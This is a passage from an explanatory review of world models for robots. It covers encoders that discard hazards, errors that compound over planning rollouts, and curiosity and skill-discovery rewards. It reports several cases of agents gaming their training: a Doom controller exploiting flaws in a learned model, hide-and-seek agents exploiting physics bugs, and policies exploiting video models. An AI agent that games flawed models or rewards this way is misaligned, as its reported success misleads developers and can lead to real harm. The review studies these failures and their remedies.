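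The detector mostly responded to the defects, but part of each score came from fine-grained noise in the background. The researchers then replaced the fast method used to shrink the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels with one that smooths the result. Smoothing removed the noise, so every anomaly score fell and many defects dropped below the threshold. The share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images had improved. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

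The researchers simulated this change, so it harmed no factory. But engineers routinely replace image-resizing software, and few would treat the replacement as a change to a safety system.

### The cause and the repair

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these flaws come less from the data than from the model and its learning method. The inspection experiment supports this best because the data stayed the same. When the detector added up absolute differences between pixels instead of squared ones, the same change in resizing cut its F1 score from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, which give small differences even less weight, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. The comparison between image models is weaker evidence because their training data differed. CLIP, the general-purpose model behind PubMedCLIP, relied on logos to recognise trucks, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not. If the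 conclusion is right, collecting more recordings won't remove such a flaw unless the training method changes too.

The researchers repaired the pretrained model without changing the classifiers built on it. In CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Adding a logo to every truck picture had reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and the repair restored it to 85.0%. For the defect detectors, they blurred each input image, which raised the scores after the resizing change from 0.80 to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and from 0.85 to 0.96 for PatchCore.

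Both repairs require someone to find the shortcut first, and both discard information. A robot that has to read warning labels would need the text features, and a blur strong enough to remove noise might also hide a hairline crack.

### One encoder, many systems

Developers usually train one large encoder and build many smaller systems on its output, so a flaw in the encoder can affect all of them. Ordinary testing may miss the flaw because the test images often contain the same printed text or noise as the training images. Developers can correct each system separately, but Kauffmann and colleagues point out that they would have to repeat the correction for every new task. A known flaw may also persist because retraining a large model is expensive.

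A system built on a base model that exaggerates a feature, such as printed text, can learn to ignore that feature if its own training data includes cases where the feature misleads. But if the base model drops a feature and stays frozen, no later training can recover it. For example, a robot's planner and collision monitor might share one encoder, and both would then miss any hazard absent from the latent state.

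Kauffmann and colleagues tested still images, not video or agents, so their error rates don't measure how often robots fail. The mechanism still carries over, since robot world models also use encoders trained without labels. Unlike a classifier's mistake, a robot's mistake also creates feedback, because it moves something on the table and changes what the camera sees next.

### Slow backgrounds and fast hazards

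JEPA training discards whatever cannot be predicted in the latent state, so a model can lose information about hazards that are hard to predict and keep useless information that is very easy to predict. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) counts discarding unpredictable information as an advantage.

When the latent state is too small to encode everything, the LeJEPA loss favours a fixed background over a moving ball. A latent number that tracks a quantity with frame-to-frame correlation ρ adds 2(1 − ρ) to the loss, so a ball with ρ = 0.9 adds 0.2, while a background that stays fixed throughout each video has ρ = 1 and adds nothing. The background also differs from one video to the next, which satisfies the penalty against collapse. In versions with a trained predictor, the loss depends on how predictable a quantity is rather than how slowly it changes,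 so a ball on a regular path may still be encoded.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal and colleagues, 2022) tested these models, known as JEPAs, on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The JEPAs located the dot well when the noise changed in every frame but failed when it stayed fixed. Models that reconstructed the image could still locate the dot with fixed noise, up to a fairly high noise level. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports the same failure in two architectures with a related training objective, and attributes it to the objective rather than the network design.

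*Predictive Closure* (2026) summarises several newer results. In one, even a small fixed pattern took over most of the latent state. In another, a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. In a third, a randomly changing visual cue determined which action earned a reward, but researchers could barely recover the cue from the latent state because the reward played no part in training. If the cue had been a warning light, the model would have dropped a safety signal because it was unpredictable.

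A common remedy, called inverse dynamics, trains the model to infer which action the agent took between two successive latent states. This forces the latent state to keep whatever the agent's actions affect. *H-JEPA* (2026) argues that JEPA training actively favours states that encode only the background, rather than merely allowing them, and adds an inverse dynamics term. In Sobal and colleagues' experiments, inverse dynamics handled every kind of noise but captured only the dot that the agent moved, missing other useful objects.

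A robot arm needs to know about a hand reaching across the table but doesn't control it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) isolates this case and finds that inverse dynamics fails when the recorded actions are random. Random actions are unrelated to the hand, whereas the actions of an arm that already stops for hands would reflect its presence. The paper's remedy is to add a reward signal, so a designer still has to specify what matters.

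*CF-JEPA* (2026) instead divides the latent state into one part that actions influence and another for everything else. LeWorldModel failed when the smallest number of distractors was added, while the divided model still worked on all four tasks with two distractors. The hand would belong in the second part, so a planner that used only the first part would still miss it.

### Scenery that uses up capacity

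Models that reconstruct images have a different problem, because every pixel counts towards their loss. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) put two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper, in front of a grid of randomly coloured squares. The robot's last action and the time elapsed fully determined the pattern, so a model could learn it, but learning it did not help the robot move. DreamerV3's average score fell from 521 to 158 on the cheetah task and from 867 to 5 on the hopper task. Its reconstructions showed the background accurately and the cheetah poorly.

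Their remedy weights the reconstruction error by its importance to the policy:

L = Σᵢ Wᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is a pixel, x̂ᵢ its reconstruction and Wᵢ a weight that grows with the effect of that pixel on the chosen action. The method averages these weights over whole objects and keeps a small uniform weight for everything else. It also discourages the encoder from storing the robot's own last action, which the model already receives. The cheetah's score on the coloured background rose to 383. The hopper's rose to 129, but only one of three training runs succeeded.

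Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, drop reconstruction altogether. RePo learns a latent state z that satisfies

maximise I(z; r | a) subject to I(z; o | a) < ε,

where r stands for rewards, o for camera images and a for actions. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and ε limits how much of the images the latent state may keep. The researchers tested it on a small wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps of experience, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none.

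The action codes that some models extract from internet video have a similar weakness. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), the model was trained to reproduce camera shake and moving backgrounds, so the codes had to describe them. Computing the loss only on the agent's pixels solved this, but training then no longer pushed the codes to represent a person approaching from the side.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RePo's model is no longer independent of the task. Its latent state, like MuZero's, can omit a hazard that doesn't affect reward. Hutson and colleagues' weights depend on the current policy, so an object that the policy doesn't yet react to receives little weight.

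### When lost reward means danger

Wang and colleagues caution against treating these experiments as evidence of danger. The simulated robots earned less reward, but a robot that runs badly or never reaches its goal has not necessarily hurt anyone. RePo's success in the room with the televisions also does not show that its latent state retains hazards. Testing that would require a separate measure of safety violations, such as collisions, and a check of whether the latent state contains the hazard.

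A model trained without labels can overlook a hazard that is hidden from its camera. Suppose a robot arm's camera shows the same cardboard box in two situations, but in one of them a person's hand is behind the box. If both situations produce the same latent state z, a planner that receives only z must treat them alike. Pushing the box is safe only when the hand isn't there. Leaving the box alone is safe in both situations, but nothing leads the planner to choose that unless its model or rules account for hazards that z may not represent.

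Wang and colleagues call this state aliasing and list several causes. The camera may never have captured the hand, the encoder may have discarded it, or the model may have failed to combine earlier images with the current one. Even when memory works correctly, it can mislead the model if the hand has moved since the camera last saw it. More memory helps when the hand is hidden, but it doesn't correct an outdated position.

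Some researchers measure safety separately from task success. Wang and colleagues cite PIGDreamer, an agent for partly hidden environments, as one example. Its training uses extra information that the agent may not have in real use. The studies they review show that missing state information changes predictions and behaviour in the environments tested, but not that every ambiguous image is dangerous. Wang and colleagues found no measured link between outdated memories and harm in deployed systems.

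Even if a world model's latent state contains every visible hazard, the model may be unable to predict what happens when a robot arm acts near one, because the recordings it learned from may contain no such action.

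## What goes wrong when an agent plans or practises inside its own model?

A world model's wrong predictions about actions missing from its recordings do little harm while it only has to predict more recordings of the same kind, but they matter much more once an agent plans with the model or trains a policy inside it. Small errors can then grow with every step of a rollout, and the search for the best outcome leads to model exploitation, in which the agent favours actions that the model wrongly predicts will go well.

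### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose the robot arm's model starts from a correct latent state. Each prediction adds a new error of at most e. From the second step on, the model also starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, and the dynamics multiply this existing error by at most L. If E(H) is the error after H steps, then

E(H) ≤ L · E(H − 1) + e.

Applying this rule from the first step to the last gives

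E(H) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

With L = 1.1, the limit is about 16e after 10 steps and about 1,164e after 50. If the model misplaces the mug by one millimetre per step, its prediction may be up to 1.6 centimetres off after 10 steps and more than a metre off after 50.

L depends on the situation. When a mug is pushed across an empty table, an error in its position stays about the same size, so L is about 1 and the errors add up to at most He. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so L is below 1 and the total error never exceeds e / (1 − L). But at the table's edge, a millimetre can decide whether the mug stays or falls, so a small error can become large in one step. Long rollouts are therefore least reliable around falls and collisions.

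The formula gives a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive a similar limit in *On Training in Imagination* for agents that learn the reward as well as the dynamics. Their limit on the error in total reward is tighter when the learned dynamics, the reward and the policy all amplify small differences less, so they recommend designing latent states that keep this amplification low.

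### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average. With 500 plans, that average rises to about 3.0, although the chosen plan is still worth 0.

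In practice, some plans are better than others. If their true values vary as much as the model's errors in estimating them, the plan with the highest estimate will still beat a randomly chosen one on average, but by only about half the predicted margin.

The errors also differ in size, which makes selection more dangerous. Suppose 90 of the 100 worthless plans resemble the recordings and have a typical error of 0.5, while the other ten are unfamiliar and have a typical error of 2. The best-looking familiar plan will then seem to be worth about 1.2, and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 3.1. The planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan because the model's errors are larger there. Model exploitation can therefore arise without any intention to cheat.

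Many planners search in rounds. They sample plans, keep those with the best scores and sample new ones similar to them. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that such a search keeps returning to plans that look better than they are because of the model's errors, and can end up with a plan that scores higher in the model than the recorded movements do. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares this to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In planning, the search itself finds the alteration, without an attacker.

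*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) measured how often the plan that a model scores best actually works. In a simulated maze with a small search, the planner's final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the best-scoring plan succeeded in only 56.2%. Choosing by score still beat chance on three of four tasks. When the agent could replan from new observations, planning succeeded on every task the researchers ran. But replanning can't undo some mistakes, such as a robot arm pushing a mug off a table.

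### An agent that won only in its own game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case of model exploitation. The researchers used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

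In early runs, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters in the model from shooting. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. These movements don't work in Doom itself, because they relied on errors in the model's approximation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the model's whole internal state, whereas a player sees only the screen, and that this made the flaws easier to find.

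They then varied how much randomness the model used when it generated the next state, a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each temperature and ran it 100 times in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

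At the lowest temperature the model was almost deterministic, and its monsters never fired. The controller survived nearly every imagined round to the end, but in the real game it scored slightly below the 210 that random movement achieved. Raising the temperature made the model more random and its flaws harder to exploit. At 1.15, the controller beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. Too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

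The controllers with the highest scores inside the model had the lowest scores in the real game, so the imagined scores did not reveal the failure. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game. Doing the same with a robot arm would mean running several possibly flawed policies on real objects.

### Exploits in hand-written simulators

Hand-written simulators have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Baker and colleagues in 2020, in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The agents moved boxes, ramps and walls in the MuJoCo physics engine, and one team earned rewards for hiding and the other for finding them.

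In an early version of a hide-and-seek simulation, the play area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then found errors in the physics. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle to make it pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

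Once someone has noticed an error of this kind, a programmer can look for the faulty rule and change it. In a learned simulator, errors are spread over millions of weights, so there is no such rule to change. Engineers may also have little to inspect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that built learned simulators and found only six with a way to look up objects' states or physical parameters while the simulation runs. They also list common faults that a policy could learn to rely on, such as objects that appear or vanish without cause and identical actions that have different results at different times.

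### Good predictions and bad choices

Developers usually judge a world model by how closely it predicts what happens next in recorded data. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that a planner needs the model to rank actions correctly, including actions that nobody took. These two requirements can conflict, a problem researchers call objective mismatch.

A model with smaller prediction errors can lead an agent to choose worse actions. Suppose one push would leave a mug 4 centimetres from its target and another would leave it 6 centimetres away. A model that predicts 9 and 11 centimetres is wrong by 5 centimetres both times, but an agent using it would still choose the better push. A model that predicts 5.5 and 5 centimetres is wrong by at most 1.5 centimetres, but the agent would choose the worse push. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of one-step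 predictions did not reliably track how well an agent performed with the model.

The way a planner measures distance can cause a similar failure. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found that a latent state can contain the relevant facts even when they barely affect the distance between states. For example, a linear probe might accurately detect whether a mug is upright, even though the latent states for an upright and a fallen mug are close together. A planner that compares its rollouts with a goal photograph would then rate the two outcomes almost the same.

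Hu and colleagues trained the model so that distances between latent states matched distances between the physical situations they represented. This improved planning over LeWorldModel on manipulation and navigation tasks. But somebody has to decide which physical quantities matter and supply their values in training, which brings back some of the human labelling these systems were meant to avoid.

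### V-JEPA 2 on a real arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested planning on physical robots with V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of the model that takes actions as input. The planner worked towards one or more goal photographs for each task. The researchers used two Franka arms in different laboratories, without further training the model on either, and attempted each task ten times in each laboratory.

The arms reached a target position every time. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and successfully moved an object they already held in 75%. In the full pick-and-place task, they succeeded in 80% of attempts with a cup and 65% with a box. The planner worked through a series of intermediate goals in this longer task, which may be why the arms did better with the box than when they only had to grasp it, but 20 attempts per task are too few for firm conclusions. The arms picked up and placed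 the box in eight of ten attempts in one laboratory and five of ten in the other.

The intermediate goals matter because the planner is reliable only a short way ahead. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this range by comparing an expert's next five movements in a simulated task with 100 random sequences. The model predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it by how close it came to a target further along the expert's path. They counted the ranking as reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences beat the expert's.

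With five-step rollouts, a model built on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, ranked movements reliably for targets up to ten steps ahead, but the tasks needed 16 to 53 steps. On recordings of a real robot, the researchers' own models had a reliable range of zero to five steps. The released V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the correct movements one step ahead but was close to chance at ten, although this robot differed from the one in its training data.

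Alrasheed and colleagues also made the predictor 81 times larger. It predicted better but couldn't plan any further ahead, which is an example of objective mismatch. They then replaced the model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. With a five-step rollout, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty. The learned model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so prediction error can't explain most of the failure.

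The score was at fault because it rates a movement as good only if it brings the arm closer to the goal. An arm that has to go around a box to reach a mug must first move away from the mug. A five-step rollout may include only the detour, not the grasp that follows.

Longer rollouts helped. Although errors build up, the model still ranked an expert's movements reliably after 30 steps, so the worst case in the formula for L didn't occur here. For distant goals, planning once and then acting without new observations succeeded in 23% of episodes. Success rose to 30% with replanning from new observations, 47% with imagining as far as the goal, and 76% with nearby intermediate goals from an expert. For now, a planner of this kind depends on someone to break the task into short stages, and whoever chooses those stages also has some control over what the arm does between them.

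### Staying close to the data

Shorter rollouts leave errors less time to grow. MBPO (2019) trains a policy on many short rollouts that each start from a state the agent has actually visited. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a compromise, because longer rollouts would let the agent connect an action with a later reward but would also expose the policy to accumulated errors and model exploitation. With L = 1.1, the error after five steps is at most about 6e, but a five-step rollout can't show a mug that falls on the sixth step. Wang and colleagues make the same point about safety in general, noting that a horizon short enough to be accurate may end before the harm occurs.

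Another approach estimates where the model is unreliable. Developers train several copies of the model, called an ensemble, on the same recordings but from different random starting weights. The copies learn to make similar predictions where the recordings contain many examples, but their predictions often differ for actions missing from the recordings. This disagreement can serve as an uncertainty estimate u(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

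MOPO, a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings, subtracts this estimate from the reward. The agent then maximises

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where λ determines how strongly the agent avoids uncertainty. In the example with 100 worthless plans, take u to be the typical error, 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones. With λ = 1, the best unfamiliar plan still wins, by about 1.1 to 0.7. With λ = 2, the best familiar plan wins, by about 0.2 to −0.9. The right λ therefore depends on how wrong the model is about unfamiliar actions, and the recordings can't show this because they don't contain those actions. If λ is too large, the agent won't try anything new, including actions that would be better and safer.

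MOReL instead treats a state and action as known if the model copies predict roughly the same outcome, and as unknown otherwise. A rollout that enters the unknown region ends there with a large penalty, so the policy learns to stay in the known region. This works well if the recordings show good behaviour, but if they show an arm that regularly knocks things over, the known region includes those movements.

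Developers can also widen the range of situations that the model predicts well. WAKER estimates the world model's error in each of several training environments and collects more data where the error is largest. This makes the model's accuracy more even across environments and doesn't require a task. But WAKER can only choose among the environments it is given. Wang and colleagues note that such results don't establish whether a particular dataset covers rare hazards.

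A simpler precaution is to limit the search. Alrasheed and colleagues had a vision-language-action policy propose eight action sequences, and the world model chose one. Success over 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. *CriticJEPA* also has one component propose plans and a frozen world model select among them. Choosing among eight proposals from a policy reduces the selection problem for two reasons. If errors are normally distributed, the largest of eight averages about 1.4 standard deviations, against 2.5 for the largest of 100. The proposals also come from a policy that has learned from what people do, so few are likely to be wildly unfamiliar.

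### Where uncertainty estimates fail

Ensembles detect disagreement, so they can miss errors that all the copies share. If the recordings never show a hand behind the cardboard box, every copy of the model may predict that pushing the box is safe. If they do, u is close to zero and neither MOPO nor MOReL intervenes. The same happens if the copies share an encoder that discards the hand.

Uncertainty also has two sources that call for different responses. If a mug tips over in half of all pushes, even a perfect model can't predict the result of each push, so more data won't help. A push that nobody has recorded is uncertain only because the model lacks data. If u doesn't separate the two, the agent may avoid harmless randomness as much as situations the model hasn't learned about.

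A numerical probability is useful only if it is accurate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 pushes a 95% chance of leaving the mug upright, the mug will stay upright in about 950 of them. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that learned models' uncertainty estimates can be inaccurate and that this affects planning. They also cite COMBO, a method whose developers found cases in which explicit uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to guide an agent. COMBO instead lowers the expected value of unfamiliar actions directly, without estimating uncertainty.

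Good calibration on average isn't enough for a planner, because the planner doesn't choose pushes at random. The 50 pushes that tip the mug over may be fast ones near the table's edge, which the model expects to reach the target soonest. If so, the planner will prefer them, and far more than 5% of its chosen pushes will fail. Wang and colleagues conclude that nothing definite about the plans an agent selects follows from average calibration. A proper test would compare the model's confidence in each chosen plan with what happened.

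These methods make an agent cautious only where its model is unreliable. The objective and the planner's safety constraints have to prevent harm that the model predicts correctly.

### Robots that practise in generated video

A policy trained inside a model keeps the mistakes it learned there, whereas a planner can correct itself with each new camera image. By 2026, several groups were training robot policies inside video models anyway, because practice on real robots is slow and expensive. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which also follow written instructions, but the video models they practise in predict the results of motor commands.

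In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a video model generates what the camera would see after each action, and a classifier gives a reward if the task appears complete in the generated images. In one example, the video shows a successful grasp, but the real arm misses the object when it makes the same movements. Reinforcement learning on that video would reward movements that fail on the real robot.

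During training, the policy's success rate inside the video model kept rising, while its success rate lagged behind in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks that the video model had to imitate. The researchers attribute the gap to a growing mismatch between the policy and the model. The model had learned from attempts by the original policy, and as training changed the policy's movements, the model had to predict more and more actions unlike those in its data.

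The main remedy was to collect new data with the improved policy and retrain the video model on it. On two groups of tasks, the original policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. Practice inside a video model trained on 2,500 of its attempts raised this to 77.5%. When 1,000 of the 2,500 attempts came from the improved policy instead, success reached 82.5%, and the scores inside and outside the model moved closer together. Many rollouts also started shortly before the critical moment of a task, such as the grasp, so that fewer errors could build up beforehand. Without this step, success was 79.7%.

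The gains carried over to physical robots. After practice in the video model, a Franka arm's success rate on three tasks, including putting bread in a toaster and opening a drawer, rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. With the AgileX Piper, a cheaper and less precise arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. An earlier method, WMPO, which also trained policies inside a video model but without these precautions, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. WMPO also used a different video model, so the precautions may not account for the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues made 30 attempts per task, all on a tabletop, and acknowledge that they have no mathematical limit on how far a policy trained this way may fall short of the best possible one.

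*HaWMPO* (2026) addresses the same problem by reducing the reward for parts of a rollout where the generated video departs badly from reality, much as MOPO penalises uncertainty. World-VLA-Loop, described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model, because a fixed model fails most often in situations that only the updated policy reaches. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls model exploitation the characteristic failure of this kind of training and recommends accepting policy updates only where the model has enough data to support them.

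Collecting new data with the updated policy is also the dangerous step for a physical robot. If the policy has learned to exploit the video model, someone has to run it on the real arm to find out, and the first sign may be a collision. Starting with slow movements and soft objects would reduce the harm, but the data would differ from normal use, which involves fast movements and breakable objects.

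## What does an agent do when nobody gives it a task?

A person supplied the goal for the planners and policies described so far, such as a photograph of the desired result, a game score or a classifier that recognises a finished task. An agent that explores without a task has only its intrinsic reward, so its behaviour depends on the formula for that reward. The common formulas measure novelty or variety, and both can favour unsafe behaviour.

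### Curiosity

A curious agent earns reward when its model predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a),

where x is the current image, a the action, x′ the next image and φ(x′) a compressed description of that image. If the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, this amounts to the squared distance between prediction and outcome. If the robot arm's model predicts that a nudge will move the mug 10 centimetres and the mug moves 14, the reward is 16. Once the prediction is off by only 1 centimetre, the reward is 1.

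Burda and colleagues trained agents on this curiosity reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no score and no signal that a round had ended. The best-performing version still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the model already predicts well, so the agent tried to stay alive. Burda and colleagues write that death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". In a few games, such as Atlantis, the agents scored lower than random play.

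"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" suggests that curiosity may suit games because designers lay them out so that progress leads to new sights. A robot's table isn't laid out that way. Dying in Breakout returns the agent to a familiar scene, but dropping a mug produces a scene the model has never predicted, and the mug stays broken. The same reward that kept the agent alive in the game would therefore reward a robot arm for breaking the mug.

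A curious agent can also be drawn to noise. If an outcome is random, the model can't learn to predict it, so the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen of static that a curious agent would never stop watching. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces it in a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Squares in the left half always look the same, while each visit to a square in the right half produces 200 new random pixels, each 0 or 1. The best guess for each pixel is 0.5, so the prediction error cannot fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for its error can receive about 7 per step on the right indefinitely, while its reward on the left shrinks towards zero.

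The oldest remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), is to reward a fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a version of this idea. Another remedy measures the error only on things the agent can affect. Burda and colleagues defeated this remedy by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel. The agent's own actions caused the randomness, so it still counted toward the error.

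Breaking crockery is like the television example, because the arm causes the breakage and the pieces scatter differently each time. A reward for reducing prediction error would drop to zero once the model had learned all it could about breakage, but the arm would break several mugs first.

### Skills that a network can tell apart

Skill discovery replaces novelty with variety. In the method outlined at the start of this report, the agent receives a random number z, and a second network tries to infer z from what the agent does. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call their version DIAYN and use the reward

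r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the second network gives to the right number after seeing state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that number in the first place. With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the network gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. If it can only guess, the reward is zero, and if it confidently names another skill, the reward is negative.

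Eysenbach and colleagues give the network states but not actions, reasoning that an observer can't tell how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move. This makes sense for telling skills apart, but for safety it means the reward may not reflect how hard the robot is gripping until the cup cracks.

In simulation, a two-legged "cheetah" trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and also to flip and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks even though the agent never received the task's reward. This is the method's main attraction, because a developer can pick out the useful skills afterwards. But falling over earns the same reward as running, provided the network recognises both.

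The reward also has an upper limit, which for ten skills is log 10, or about 2.3. An arm could come close to it by holding ten slightly different poses. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) identifies the tendency to prefer static skills as a general fault of such objectives and proposes a method, LSD, that rewards movement.

### Skills that travel as far as possible

In LSD and its successors, z is a direction, and a learned function φ places every state on a kind of map. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

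r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

the distance moved on the map in direction z. To stop φ from inflating distances, training requires that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for any two states x and y, where d is some measure of distance between them. In LSD it is ordinary straight-line distance.

Adding up this reward over an attempt of T steps cancels every intermediate state, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

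Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z.

The total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Suppose a small robot can drive 10 metres before time runs out, z points east, and φ gives the robot's position. A patch of broken glass lies ahead, from 3 to 5 metres east and extending 2 metres to either side of the robot's straight path. Driving straight across earns 10. The shortest way round goes diagonally to one corner of the patch and then along its edge, and the robot ends about 9.4 metres east. It therefore earns about 0.6 more by crossing the glass.

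If the agent had enough time to reach the far wall by either route, both routes would earn the same total reward, so the reward would still give it no reason to go round. Learning algorithms also usually count later rewards slightly less, which again favours the direct route because it makes progress sooner.

The choice of the distance d changes what the agent seeks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, train a distance that is larger for changes that are hard to achieve with the agent's current skills. As the agent masters a movement, the reward for it shrinks. In simulated robot tasks, the agent learned to move objects without supervision. A robot arm trained this way would soon get little reward for waving about and would start moving objects such as a mug, which makes it both more capable and more likely to break something.

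Other experiments confirm that variety includes unwanted behaviour. Yang (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, reports that a simulated cheetah trained by earlier methods learned to roll in all directions. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, used such behaviour deliberately. They wanted examples of a simulated point colliding with a block to teach a second agent where the danger lay, and this unsafe exploration was useful because it happened in a simulation. They trained four skills with a method based on DIAYN, and all four ran into the block when started from random positions, although some of those positions may have been right next to it. Even to collect this data, they had to add a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, because the agent otherwise got stuck on the block.

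### Adding human preferences

The obvious fix is to tell the agent what counts as unsafe. Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in their work on safety-aware skill discovery. A user defines the constraints in advance, a separate network called a safety critic learns to predict violations, and training steers the agent's skills away from them. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) argue in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* that such a method is limited to what the user already knows and can't respond to hazards the agent discovers during training.

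Their own method, HaSD, asks for judgements while the agent learns. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A network then learns a reward r̂ that explains the choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two stretches, it predicts that the person prefers the first with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 2 and 0, for instance, P is about 0.88. The agent then maximises

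α · r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where α sets the weight of human preferences against variety. A larger α gives better-behaved skills but fewer kinds of them. A variant called α-HaSD trains one policy on several values of α, from 0 to 1, so that a user can choose the balance afterwards.

In most of the experiments a formula played the part of the human. For a simulated round room with four hazardous areas, it favoured paths that went far from the start and subtracted a point for every step inside a hazard. LSD's skills covered the whole room and ignored the hazards, as the sum above would suggest, while HaSD's skills covered most of the room and avoided them. The researchers then trained a controller to reach 1,000 random goals by choosing among the learned skills, without telling it where the hazards were:

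| Method | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD (variety only) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD (variety and preferences) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL+PbRL (preferences first, then variety) | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL (true score first, then variety) | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN (distinguishable skills) | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD cut the hazard cost by 44% and reduced the share of goals reached by one percentage point. The controller still entered hazards because the skills made safe movement easier but did not prevent unsafe movement.

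The researchers then tested five simulated bodies in a second room, also with four hazards. For a simple point and a racing car, HaSD gave a better balance than LSD. For an ordinary car, a robot dog and an ant, LSD learned no useful skills, and its hazard cost was low because the agents covered little ground. A low violation count may therefore mean only that an agent hardly moves.

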